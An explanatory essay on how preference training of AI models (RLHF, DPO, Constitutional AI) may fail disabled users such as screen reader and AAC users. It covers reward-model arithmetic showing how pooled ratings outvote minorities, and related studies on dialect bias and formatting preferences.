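# Disabled Users as a Test of Whether Preference Training Serves Minority Needs

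## How preference training works and who the disabled users are

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers tune a language model on judgements of which answers are better. Raters supply these judgements, usually through pairwise comparison, in which they read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Their choices affect the tone, length and layout of answers from assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who use a screen reader (software that turns on-screen text into speech or braille), speak through a communication device or need simplified text get the same assistants as everyone else, but developers seldom report whether any of their raters are among them.

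Whether preference-trained assistants work for disabled users depends on how well they generalize to minority needs, meaning how well they serve people whose needs were rare or absent among their raters. A need here is what a person requires to understand, use or act safely on an answer, while a preference is what the person picks or says they like. The two often coincide, but training uses only the picks.

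### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with the start of a sentence about who was the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

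The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions paired with good answers and continue next-token training on them, counting only the model's errors on the answers. The model learns the form of an exchange and what a good answer looks like, but not which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid.

Comparisons supply that. Developers take a question, have a model write two answers and ask a rater to choose. They then use a large collection of such choices to train a reward model, which is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, the reward. To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, then

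P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks about the side effects of a medicine. Answer A is a table, and answer B gives the same facts in five plain sentences. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the table is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A difference of 2 would raise the chance to about 88%, and equal scores would make it 50%.

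Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable. For each comparison, it reduces a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater picks the table and 1.31 if the rater picks the sentences, so the less probable choice produces the larger correction. The formula includes the question and the answers but not the person choosing, so it combines choices from very different people into one score, which can seriously harm a minority.

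The last step is to optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Because the reward only approximates what raters want, a model trained without this penalty tends to over-optimize, producing answers that score well but that people dislike. Lambert also mentions length bias as a known complication of the method, and an overlong answer is a greater burden on a person who has to listen to all of it than on a person who can skim.

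The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard three-step form dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI presented in 2022.

### DPO and written principles

Direct preference optimization (DPO), first published in May 2023, uses the same comparisons but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For any given reward, an equation gives the language model that best balances earning that reward against staying close to the starting model. Rearranging the equation gives the reward for an answer. Apart from a term that cancels in any comparison, this reward is a constant times the logarithm of how much likelier the tuned model makes the answer than the starting model did. Developers put this quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the score and train the language model directly on the raters' choices. Training on each comparison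 widens the gap in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer. As Lambert points out, DPO still learns a reward model, only an implicit one. DPO therefore changes little about whose judgement counts, because the same choices go into the same formula.

In Constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic introduced and uses for its Claude models, people write a list of principles and a language model does much of the judging. The model first answers a question, then criticizes its answer against one of the principles and revises it, repeating this step several times. Developers fine-tune the model on the final revision. A feedback model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These picks replace the human comparisons, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged.

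Feedback from a model is much cheaper than feedback from people. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human data is noisy but has little bias, while data from models has little noise but a lot of bias. This assumes that the raters represent the users, and a pool of sighted raters may have a bias of its own when the user is blind. Written principles can help when the pool is unrepresentative. For example, a developer can specify that answers must make sense when read aloud, without having to recruit people who listen to them. But a model then has to judge which answers meet that standard, and it may judge badly.

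Preference training is only one of several steps that shape an assistant before anyone uses it. Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, and they now do a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check, such as mathematics. Some recent recipes train ten or more specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. The assistant also receives a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally does not see.

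Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. This is the reason to suspect it in particular when a disabled person finds an answer hard to use, since much of what such a person needs is the right length, layout and wording. But supervised fine-tuning also teaches formatting, and a developer can ask for tables in a system prompt. A researcher who finds that a finished assistant gives blind people poor answers has therefore found a fault in the product without identifying its cause. To show that preference training is responsible, the researcher would have to compare versions of the same model with and without it, or with different raters, and most studies of disabled users do neither.

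### Disabled people and what they need from an answer

The usual worldwide figure is 1.3 billion people with a significant disability, or 16% of the population, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Disability* (2023).

People disagree about what makes someone disabled. The social model of disability distinguishes an impairment, such as blindness, from disability, which arises when society builds things that only work for people without the impairment. Under this model, an inaccessible website is the problem to fix, whereas under the older medical model the problem is the person's eyes. WHO's position is close to the social model but not identical to it. In WHO's *Disability and health*, disability results from the interaction of a health condition with personal and environmental factors, and an older WHO fact file describes people as "disabled by society, not just by their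 bodies". Under both the social model and WHO's account, an AI's answer can be part of what disables a user. For example, a table that a screen reader turns into a string of loose numbers is a barrier, and the information could have been laid out differently.

**Blind and low-vision users** often listen to answers through a screen reader, which reads text in sequence, so they cannot glance down the page for the part that matters. A long preamble delays everything after it, and a direction like "the button on the right" is little help. People with low vision may instead magnify the text and see only a few words at a time.

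Bourne, Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in prevalence of blindness and distance and near vision impairment*, pooled population surveys that had tested people's eyesight and excluded those that relied on self-report. They estimated that 43.3 million people were blind in 2020 and that another 295 million had moderate or severe vision impairment. They classed people as blind if they could not make out at three metres what a person with normal sight can make out at sixty, or if they had a very narrow field of view. WHO's *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023) gives a total of at least 2.2 billion people with impaired near or distance vision, including 826 million with untreated age-related loss of close-up vision, which reading glasses would correct for most of them. None of these figures is a count of people who use screen readers.

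For **AAC users**, the difficulty is entering words. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the devices and methods people use when they cannot rely on speech, from picture boards to tablets that speak typed text aloud. Users may select letters or symbols by touch, by eye gaze, by pointing with the head, or by waiting while the device scans through the options, and some compose only a few words a minute. They need a model that can work from very little input. When it expands that input into a sentence, it has to preserve their meaning, because the device will speak the sentence as theirs.

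The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) guide *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)* cites an estimate that 97 million people worldwide, including 5 million Americans, may benefit from AAC. RERC on AAC's *Priorities for Future AAC Research and Development* (2024), a white paper from a US research centre, gives the same numbers for people who cannot rely on speech alone to be understood. Actual use is lower, with more than 2 million people in the United States communicating with AAC devices, according to ASHA's *Back-to-School* (2026). The gap looks wider in the United Kingdom, where ASHA cites an estimate that 0.5% of the population needs AAC and a survey in which service providers knew of only 0.0155% using a powered aid. That is about one in 32 people who need AAC, though the two figures come from separate studies and many people use AAC without a powered device.

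**People with intellectual disabilities** may need text simplification, which means rewriting a text so that a given group of readers can understand it. The rewritten text usually has short sentences and common words, and explains any hard words that have to stay. Leaving things out also makes a text easier, but it can remove a warning the reader needs.

US disability surveys do not count people with intellectual disabilities separately. The nearest category is "cognition", which in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Prevalence of Disabilities and Health Care Access by Disability Status and Type* covers serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions. Somebody with dementia or a brain injury could well answer yes, so the figure for cognitive disability cannot be used for intellectual disability. Disabled World, a website that compiles official statistics,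 puts cognitive disability at 5.4% of the US population in 2023.

**Neurodivergent users** have a cognitive profile such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia, and their needs can conflict. An autistic person may want every step spelled out and no figures of speech. A person with ADHD may lose track halfway through that answer, and a dyslexic reader may mind its length more than its tone. WHO's *Autism* (2025) estimates that about 1 in 127 people were autistic in 2021, and WHO (2025) elsewhere puts the number at nearly 62 million. *Autism* adds that some well-controlled studies found substantially higher rates and that the rate in many poorer countries is unknown. These estimates don't count neurodivergent people who aren't autistic.

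**Deaf users** can read text answers on a screen, but for those who grew up with a sign language, written English may be a second language with a quite different grammar. An assistant that answers only by voice is useless to them. According to WHO's *Deafness and hearing loss* (2026), 430 million people, over 5% of the world's population, have disabling hearing loss. The number of signers must be far smaller, because most people who are hard of hearing communicate in spoken language and WHO notes that only some deaf people sign.

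These groups overlap, so adding the figures together would count some people more than once. For example, ASHA cites an estimate that 25% to 30% of autistic children in Australia have limited speech and would benefit from AAC.

### Why the counts differ

Who counts as disabled depends a good deal on the survey questions. In the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of US households, the Census Bureau asks six yes-or-no questions about difficulties such as hearing and seeing. The Washington Group Short Set, an international alternative, also has six questions. Miller, Vickers and Scanlon (2021), in *Comparison of American Community Survey and Washington Group Disability Questions*, found that five of the six overlap in content and that the main difference is in the answer options. The Washington Group offers four: no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, and cannot do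 at all. The standard international cutoff excludes people who report only "some difficulty".

When the Census Bureau proposed adopting the international set of questions for 2025, the National Council on Disability (2023), a US federal advisory body, recommended against it. The Census Bureau (2024) reported objections that the new cutoff would lower the estimated number of people with disabilities. A person with low vision who can still read large print might count as disabled under one set of questions but not the other, even though they need the same things from an AI model's answer.

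Official figures often differ in this way. CDC's *Disability and Health Data Now* reports that 28.7% of US adults, about 70 million people, had a functional disability in 2022, far above WHO's 16% for the world. Another CDC page, also citing 2022 data, gives just over 61 million. For vision alone, Disabled World lists 2.5% of the whole US population from the Census Bureau's survey and 5.5% of adults from the CDC's. The Census Bureau's figure includes children, who seldom have poor sight, but that explains only part of the more than twofold gap.

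Official surveys also miss some disabled people. Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues (2024), in *Disability data futures*, argue that questions about functioning overlook many people with long COVID, other chronic conditions or psychiatric disabilities. They also cite a review of thirty nationally representative US government surveys, none of which had a protocol for making data collection accessible to disabled people. People who could not use a questionnaire may therefore be missing from the results.

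## Why disabled users could test generalization to minority needs

Saying that a model serves a minority can mean that it gives those people the answers they would pick, gives them answers they can understand and act on, or doesn't demean them. These are matters of preference, need and respect, and a model can do well on one while failing another.

### Preference, need and respect

A dyslexic student might always choose a study guide with tight lines, which looks like the handouts everyone else gets, over one with wide spacing, even though the student reads the tight version more slowly and remembers less of it. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to score the tight layout higher. Recruiting more dyslexic raters would not correct this if they chose the same way.

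In one of the experiments in *Preference versus performance*, people planned journeys on two maps of the Paris Metro, one with the usual straight lines and 45-degree angles and one with curves. They were faster with the curved map, but their speed was unrelated to which map they preferred. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 users worked through 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models. The study collected 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to carry one out. Preferences again did not accurately predict which plans helped. Users were about as successful with plans they had rejected as with plans they had preferred, and short plans tended to win comparisons without being more useful.

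The student may not want classmates to notice the wide spacing, and imposing it anyway would be paternalistic. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone rather than the goal itself. On this view, the student's choice and reading speed are both evidence of what matters to them.

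Suppose a person with an intellectual disability asks a model about a new medicine. The model answers in short, friendly sentences written for an adult, but leaves out the warning about alcohol. The person likes the answer, and nothing in it is patronizing, but they could end up in hospital if they drink while taking the medicine.

In another case, a blind person asks how to use a new washing machine. The model gives accurate directions they can follow by touch, but opens by praising them for being so brave. In a comparison, they might well pick this answer over a polite one that tells them to press the blue button, because it lets them do their laundry. The training data would record only that they picked it, not that it also demeaned them.

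Researchers can test respect for disabled people separately from usability. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) evaluated seven open-source reward models on BBQ, a set of short stories, each followed by a question such as who committed a crime. The options are the person a stereotype would suggest, the other person, and "unknown". All seven did worse on stories about disabled people than on stories about some other groups, such as women. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may do better. But even one that answered every question correctly could favour a table that a screen reader garbles, because BBQ doesn't test whether anyone can use an answer.

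### Three ways to lose a need

Preference training can fail to meet a need because the need never appeared in the data. If no raters listen to answers instead of reading them, nobody will reject an answer for being confusing when read aloud. A need can be missing even when the raters include people who have it, because they can only choose between the answers they are shown. For example, a blind rater comparing two answers about how to use a washing machine cannot choose a description of the buttons by touch if neither answer includes one. The reward model will still score answers that do include one, using whatever it learned from other people's choices.

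Alternatively, some raters needed plain sentences and chose them, but most chose the table, so the table got the higher score. A pairwise comparison also doesn't record how much the choice mattered, so a sighted rater's mild preference for a table counts as much as a blind rater's inability to use it. Jutta Treviranus, who founded and directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University, criticizes majority rule in general on these grounds in This is HCD's podcast interview *The Human Starburst* (2026). She says that the critical needs of people at the edges lose to the more trivial needs of people in the middle.

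The rating task can also fail to capture what disabled users need, even when they are among the raters and aren't outvoted. Suppose a blind rater at a desk compares two recipes, with time to replay each, and picks the more detailed one. Later, cooking from it with wet hands, they can't get back to step six. They had judged which recipe seemed better, not which one they could cook from. For some raters, comparing two long answers may be so hard that their choices reveal little about what they need.

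A developer could tell these causes apart by retraining. If adding comparisons from people who have the need solves the problem, the original data didn't cover that need. If the added comparisons change little, but a reward model trained only on these people's choices works well for them, other raters were outvoting them. If the answers that model scores highest also fail them in use, the rating task is probably at fault. An outside researcher who has only the finished assistant can't run these tests.

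It is hard to establish that a need is absent from the data. In *We Count*, a talk for a workshop of the web standards body W3C, Treviranus describes testing models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She tried them on a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. All of them chose to drive on and would have run her friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back when the models had been trained on more examples of people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models made the same choice with greater confidence, because they had learned that people in wheelchairs move forward.

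The data included wheelchair users, but none who moved the way this one did. This is an anecdote about driving models, which she dates to 2015 in the talk and 2013 in the interview, and she gives no figures. Still, the same thing could happen to a user who lost their sight last year if an assistant's blind raters were all fluent with a screen reader.

### The argument for disabled users as a test population

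In the same talk, Treviranus calls disabled people "the stress testers of our systems". Since 1979 she has asked almost everyone she meets what they need to thrive. When she plots the answers, about 80% of the needs fall in the middle 20% of the space, and the other 20% are scattered across the rest, where disabled people tend to be. Products work well for people in the middle, less well further out, and often not at all at the edge. She describes the data as informal, so the percentages are better treated as illustrative.

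Applied to preference training, the argument has four premises:

1. Disabled users' needs differ from those of typical raters for reasons that researchers can identify.
2. Researchers can often check by outcome whether an answer worked, without relying only on opinion.
3. Disabled people are scarce in rater pools, so a model that serves them has generalized.
4. The results tell us something about other minorities.

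### Needs with identifiable causes

Because screen readers read text in sequence, a researcher can predict before running any experiment that a long preamble will slow their users down. The researcher can then write two answers that differ only in the relevant feature and know in advance which should work better. Researchers can't make such predictions about many other minorities. For example, they can infer very little about how long somebody wants answers to be from that person's membership in a small religious denomination.

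The differences can be modest, though. In *THERIF* (2023), 485 readers, about half of whom had dyslexia or scored highly on a dyslexia questionnaire, rated and adjusted reading formats. The dyslexic readers preferred wider spacing, and formats that the other readers voted down were more likely to appeal to them. But the two groups' preferences overlapped a lot, so a model tuned to the other readers would suit many dyslexic people reasonably well.

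One objection is that disabled people differ greatly from one another. Treviranus herself says that the only thing they have in common in the data is distance from the average, and that blind people's needs vary a lot depending on whether they were born blind. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) note in *DisaBench* that two Deaf people may have very different access needs. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What Is the Point of Fairness?*, draw on Anna Lauren Hoffmann's work to argue that fairness methods rely on well-defined traits, and disability is not one.

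Researchers therefore can't treat "disabled users" as a single test group, but they can define a group by how its members use the answer. People who listen through a screen reader share a constraint even if they have little else in common. Testing such a group supports only a narrower claim, since a good result with screen reader users doesn't show that the model serves people who need text simplification. Grouping users this way also leaves out people whose needs are unusual within their own group, like Treviranus's friend.

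Bennett and Keyes also warn that unless work on AI and disability centres people who are marginalized in several ways at once, "we risk only helping the most privileged". A panel of blind testers recruited online and in English would probably include many people with good equipment and years of practice. A model could pass their test and still fail an elderly blind person who has just started using a screen reader.

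### Checking success by outcome

Testing with disabled users has the advantage that researchers can check whether a response worked, which matters given how badly preferences predicted successful plans. They can time how long a listener takes to find the step in a recipe that gives the oven temperature, or question someone about a simplified leaflet they have read. An AAC user can check whether the sentence their device spoke was the one they meant. With an answer about immigration policy, researchers can mostly just ask people whether they agree with it or think it fair.

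The questions in these checks have to come from the original text. If the researcher writes them from a simplified leaflet that leaves out the alcohol warning, every reader can get full marks without seeing the warning.

A harder problem is that people disagree about some needs, and a timed task can't settle whether an answer is pitying. Kim and colleagues found that annotators with lived experience of disability agreed far more about physical harm than about pity, and suggest separating outputs that no model should ever produce from outputs whose acceptability depends on a community's norms.

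People also disagree about which outcomes are good. Bennett and Keyes discuss computer vision systems that aim to diagnose autism from children's facial expressions and movements. The developers assume that earlier diagnosis is better, but Bennett and Keyes doubt this because the label can expose a child to stigma and harmful therapies, even if the system works equally well for every race and gender. An assistant that rewrites an autistic person's emails to sound less autistic raises the same issue. A researcher who counts replies would see an increase as success, but the sender may feel that the assistant is teaching them to hide who they are.

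Outcome checks are therefore most convincing when the user sets the goal and it is clear whether they reached it. A large share of requests to assistants meet both conditions, including requests for instructions, explanations and help with forms, but most questions about whether a response is respectful do not.

### Scarcity among raters

Machine learning researchers test generalization on examples that were not in the training data. By the same logic, disabled users test generalization only if their needs were rare in training. If a third of the raters were blind, a model that worked for blind people might have learned this directly from those raters.

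There is some evidence that disabled people are scarce in rater pools. *THERIF* recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and could not find enough dyslexic people there to fill every age group equally. But for most rater pools, nobody outside the developer can check how many disabled people took part, and the developer may not know either. Elle lists nine features for each speaker in PRISM, a dataset built to record whose feedback it contains. They include religion and marital status but not disability.

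Asking raters whether they are disabled would only partly help. Bennett and Keyes note that disabled people choose strategically whether to disclose a disability, and that some do not identify as disabled. Others have no diagnosis to disclose, which is why *THERIF* used a questionnaire. A pool of several hundred raters very likely includes people with dyslexia or ADHD, whether or not anyone asked, but it is much safer to assume that it includes nobody who types by eye gaze.

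Not knowing who the raters were makes good results harder to interpret than bad ones. If an assistant serves blind users well, the model may have generalized from sighted raters, some raters may have been blind, or the developer may have written accessibility into its principles. If the assistant serves blind users badly, that is a quality-of-service harm (one group gets worse or less usable answers than others) whoever the raters were, although the cause is still unknown. To claim generalization, a researcher would need a model trained on ratings from people whose access needs were recorded.

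### What research on dialect adds

The fourth premise, that we can learn about other minorities from the results, is the least certain. One way to judge it is to look at a minority for whom researchers have tested reward models directly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested them on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that Black people speak in the United States and Canada.

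They started from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. Removing items with computer code left 1,843. They used rule-based software to convert the prompts and answers from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language, and had 17 reward models score both versions. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher.

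All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For example, one model correctly favoured a refusal in response to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the converted prompt dropped the word "is".

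Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models, on average, scored the White Mainstream English version of an answer higher than the African American Language version, by a moderate to large margin. This held even when the prompt was in African American Language, so the scores would push an assistant towards replying in a different dialect from the user's. The researchers used a dialect classifier to check the public preference datasets behind these models and found little African American Language, which they suggest partly explains the drop in accuracy.

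The main weakness is the conversion software, which produced phrases like "deh owner of deh device", so some of the drop may be due to strange spelling. When Mire and colleagues had the models score 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, the results were mixed, with slightly more models favouring African American Language than favouring mainstream English. Those texts were mostly social media posts, scored without a prompt, so this test is imperfect too.

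In later work, *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, keeping the answer to each problem identical across dialects. The differences were small and depended on the task, favouring standard English on algorithm problems and African American English on planning. These results don't contradict *Rejected Dialects*, which also varied the dialect of the answers, but they are evidence against a fixed penalty for African American English.

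Elle also found gaps outside preference training. Models with only pretraining were worse at predicting African American English, and fine-tuned models lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on problems written in it. Elle trained no models, so the study can't show how much each stage contributed. The same limit applies to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), in which all six models tested assigned higher probability to standard English continuations, even after a passage in African American English.

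The method in *Rejected Dialects* is well suited to studying disability. A researcher could write the same answer as a table and as plain sentences, or with and without a preamble, and see which version a reward model scores higher. This would test preference training more directly than studying a finished assistant would. The paper's suggested explanation may also apply, since reward models have probably been trained on few choices by people who listen to their answers. The 4% figure would not transfer, because it depends on the paper's texts and models.

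Access needs also differ from dialect in ways that matter for training. A dialect is visible in the user's question, so a model could learn to respond to it, but "How do I reset my router?" looks the same whether or not the person asking is blind. Even a model that has learned what blind users need can't tell from that question whether to use what it has learned. Prejudice probably plays a different part too. Some people consider African American Language inferior or offensive, as Mire and colleagues discuss, but few look down on an accessible format such as a numbered list.

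It is also less clear that a chatbot should match a user's dialect than that it should adapt its format to a user's disability. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. A blind person whose screen reader garbles a table would probably welcome getting the information in sentences.

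The fourth premise is more plausible for people who share a practical constraint than for minorities in general. A sighted person who listens to an answer while driving has nearly the same problem as a blind listener, and someone reading in a second language may benefit from text simplification. A religious minority that wants models to represent its beliefs fairly would learn much less from a study of screen readers. Treviranus makes a broader claim. Her team built an early model that played down the most typical data so that it had to learn from less typical examples, and she says such systems transfer better to new contexts. She gives no figures, so this is still a hypothesis.

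### People as test instruments

Treviranus also calls disabled people "the canaries in the coal mine". Miners took canaries underground because the birds would collapse first, which is a grim model for a research programme. In *Living in an Algorithmic Error*, Forlano, a disabled person who has lived with a "smart" medical device for over ten years, describes how the body becomes "both a hopeful and harmful testbed". When such a device fails, the person wearing it suffers the consequences, even if engineers learn something useful.

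Helping disabled people could also become an excuse. Bennett and Keyes observe that systems that identify faces for blind people are also surveillance technology, and that people who question them may be shamed for opposing something that helps the blind. Similarly, a company could test its assistant on blind users and advertise the result as proof that its model generalizes, without fixing the faults those users found.

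These objections seem to be more about how researchers should run the tests than whether they should run them. Not testing an assistant with blind people doesn't protect them, because they'll encounter the same faults at home. But if the main aim is to learn about other minorities, disabled participants are doing work that mostly benefits someone else. Treviranus wants disabled people to frame the problem from the beginning, instead of designers imagining their needs through personas and empathy exercises. Kim and colleagues partly did this by giving disabled contributors what amounted to a veto over which harms to include. Researchers can also pay participants properly and, for a risky task like taking medicine, ask them what they would do next instead of having them do it.

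The case for testing doesn't depend on the fourth premise. If an assistant gives worse answers to blind people, that is worth finding out and fixing even if researchers learn nothing about anyone else from it.

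## How pooling preferences can outvote a minority

Raters who need plain answers can be outvoted even when they reliably pick them, and simple arithmetic shows how large their group must be to avoid this.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects comparisons between a long, heavily formatted answer and a short, plain one with the same facts. Sighted readers make up 95% of the raters, and they pick the formatted answer 65% of the time. The other 5% use screen readers and pick the formatted answer 5% of the time. Each rater judges the same number of pairs, and nothing in the questions shows who is asking.

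The formatted answer wins 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 62% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model matches that rate by scoring the formatted answer about 0.49 higher, which is ln(0.62 / 0.38). With only sighted raters, the gap would be 0.62, so the screen reader users narrow it a little. Their choices alone would put the plain answer ahead by 2.94.

| Screen reader users in the pool | Formatted answer wins | Reward gap in its favour |
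|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 0.5% | 64.7% | 0.61 |
| 5% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 41% | −0.36 |

The plain answer wins only if screen reader users supply more than a quarter of the comparisons. They would supply less than that in a pool that mirrored the world's population, since all disabled people together make up about 16% of it.

The finished assistant can also be more one-sided than its raters. Suppose it wrote each kind of answer half the time before this stage. Training that fully optimized its objective would multiply the odds of a formatted answer by e^(gap / w), where w is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The assistant would then format 62% of its answers at w = 1, the same rate at which raters chose formatted answers, and over 99% at w = 0.1.

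### What the votes leave out

Suppose the formatting saves each of 95 sighted people five seconds but makes each of five screen reader users lose three minutes. The sighted people save 475 seconds in total and the screen reader users lose 900, so the group would be better off with the plain answer. But if everyone votes for the answer that suits them, the formatted answer wins 95 to 5.

The screen reader users can't give their votes more weight when an answer is especially bad for them. In the worked example, if they rejected the formatted answer every time, its win rate would fall from 62% to 61.75% and the gap from 0.49 to 0.48. Those figures would be the same even if the formatted answer wasted half an hour of their time.

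*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that standard training gives less weight to the people who feel most strongly. Under simplifying assumptions, each rater's influence is proportional to the variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking a given answer. If the pair in the worked example were typical, a screen reader user's variance would be 0.05 × 0.95 and a sighted reader's would be 0.65 × 0.35, so the screen reader user would count for about a fifth as much.

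In the paper's example, 70% of users gain 1 from an option and the other 30% lose a larger amount. If that loss is 10, users lose 2.3 on average, but the option still wins 51% of comparisons, so training selects it.

Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss that counts only whether the reward model ranks each pair the way the rater did. With simulated users, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method's guarantee assumes that people differ from the average symmetrically, and a small group with one strong need breaks that assumption. In the worked example, the new loss would still favour the formatted answer, because most of the votes went to it.

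### When the question reveals the need

If some questions include "I use a screen reader", the reward model can learn to score plain answers higher for those questions while still favouring formatting for others. Neither group of raters is outvoted, because the model no longer has to apply the same rule to both kinds of question.

The difficulty is the small amount of data. Suppose the developer has 10,000 comparisons, 500 of them from screen reader users, and one in ten of those 500 mentions the screen reader. That leaves 50 examples, or 0.5% of the data. The plain answer would win 47 or 48 of them, which is clear evidence for one simple rule. But the model would also have to learn from the same 50 examples how to describe a chart, when a list is still useful, and that somebody who mentions VoiceOver (Apple's screen reader) needs the same treatment. It may learn more from them than one would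 expect, because a reward model starts out as a language model already trained on text about screen readers. The other 450 comparisons don't mention the screen reader, so they stay in the general pool, where the majority outvotes them.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context". Using a screen reader is hidden context unless the question mentions it. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' preferences. Most customers are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The change slightly improves the chatbot for most users but is disastrous for those who can't afford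 college without the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, standard preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. With two answers, this is the pooled win rate. With more, the ranking of any two also depends on which other answers the raters saw.

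Suppose 60 sighted raters rank a table first, plain sentences second and a rambling paragraph last, while 40 screen reader users rank the sentences first, the paragraph second and the table last. The table beats each of the others 60% of the time. The sentences beat the table only 40% of the time but always beat the paragraph, for an average of 70%, so they get the highest reward even though most raters prefer the table. This happens only because the paragraph is included in the comparisons. For a 5% minority's favorite to get the highest reward in the same way, the comparisons would have to include more than 18 answers that everyone ranks below it.

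They also prove that no method can always recover average utility (how much an answer is worth to people on average) from comparisons alone. The worked example suggests why. A pool in which every rater picks the formatted answer 62% of the time has the same win rate as the pool with 5% screen reader users. If each rater contributes a single anonymous comparison, the two datasets look identical.

Simply giving more weight to strong preferences isn't necessarily the solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For access needs, developers can avoid this problem by checking outcomes.

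### How badly a pooled reward can serve people

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a model could have given its users to the average utility they get after training. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

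If each user gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Users may therefore get only 40% of the utility they could have had.

The proof relies on a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose 4.8% of users value a plain answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the plain answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. The minority almost always chooses the plain answer, which offsets the majority's slight tendency to choose against it, so the plain answer wins half its comparisons, as every other answer does. Its average utility is 0.048, compared with 0.019 for any other answer, but the developer can't tell this from the comparisons, however many they collect.

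Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in the pooled comparisons, rather than fitting a reward. RLHF and DPO do worse, and once the penalty for drifting is included, their distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the case that proves this, training picks the favourite of a tiny minority over an answer that would have given the majority a modest benefit. Pooling can therefore fail the majority as well as the minority, though the minority loses whenever it is simply outvoted.

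These are worst cases built to prove theorems, so they don't predict how a real assistant performs. Average utility is also a weak standard for a small group, because a method could achieve the best possible average and still leave 5% of users with answers they can't use.

### Do raters and reward models really favour formatting?

The worked example assumed that sighted raters pick the formatted answer 65% of the time. The best recent evidence about real voters comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from the site. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the model and other formatting. After further adjustment for length and language,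 the figure for bold was 11%, greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and lists no longer had a significant association with winning.

These effects are modest, since odds 11% above even mean winning 52.6% of the time. They were also smaller in longer conversations, where the figure for bold fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. Zilinskas and colleagues didn't vary the formatting while holding the content fixed, so they can't tell whether voters liked the bold text itself or whether better answers happened to use more of it.

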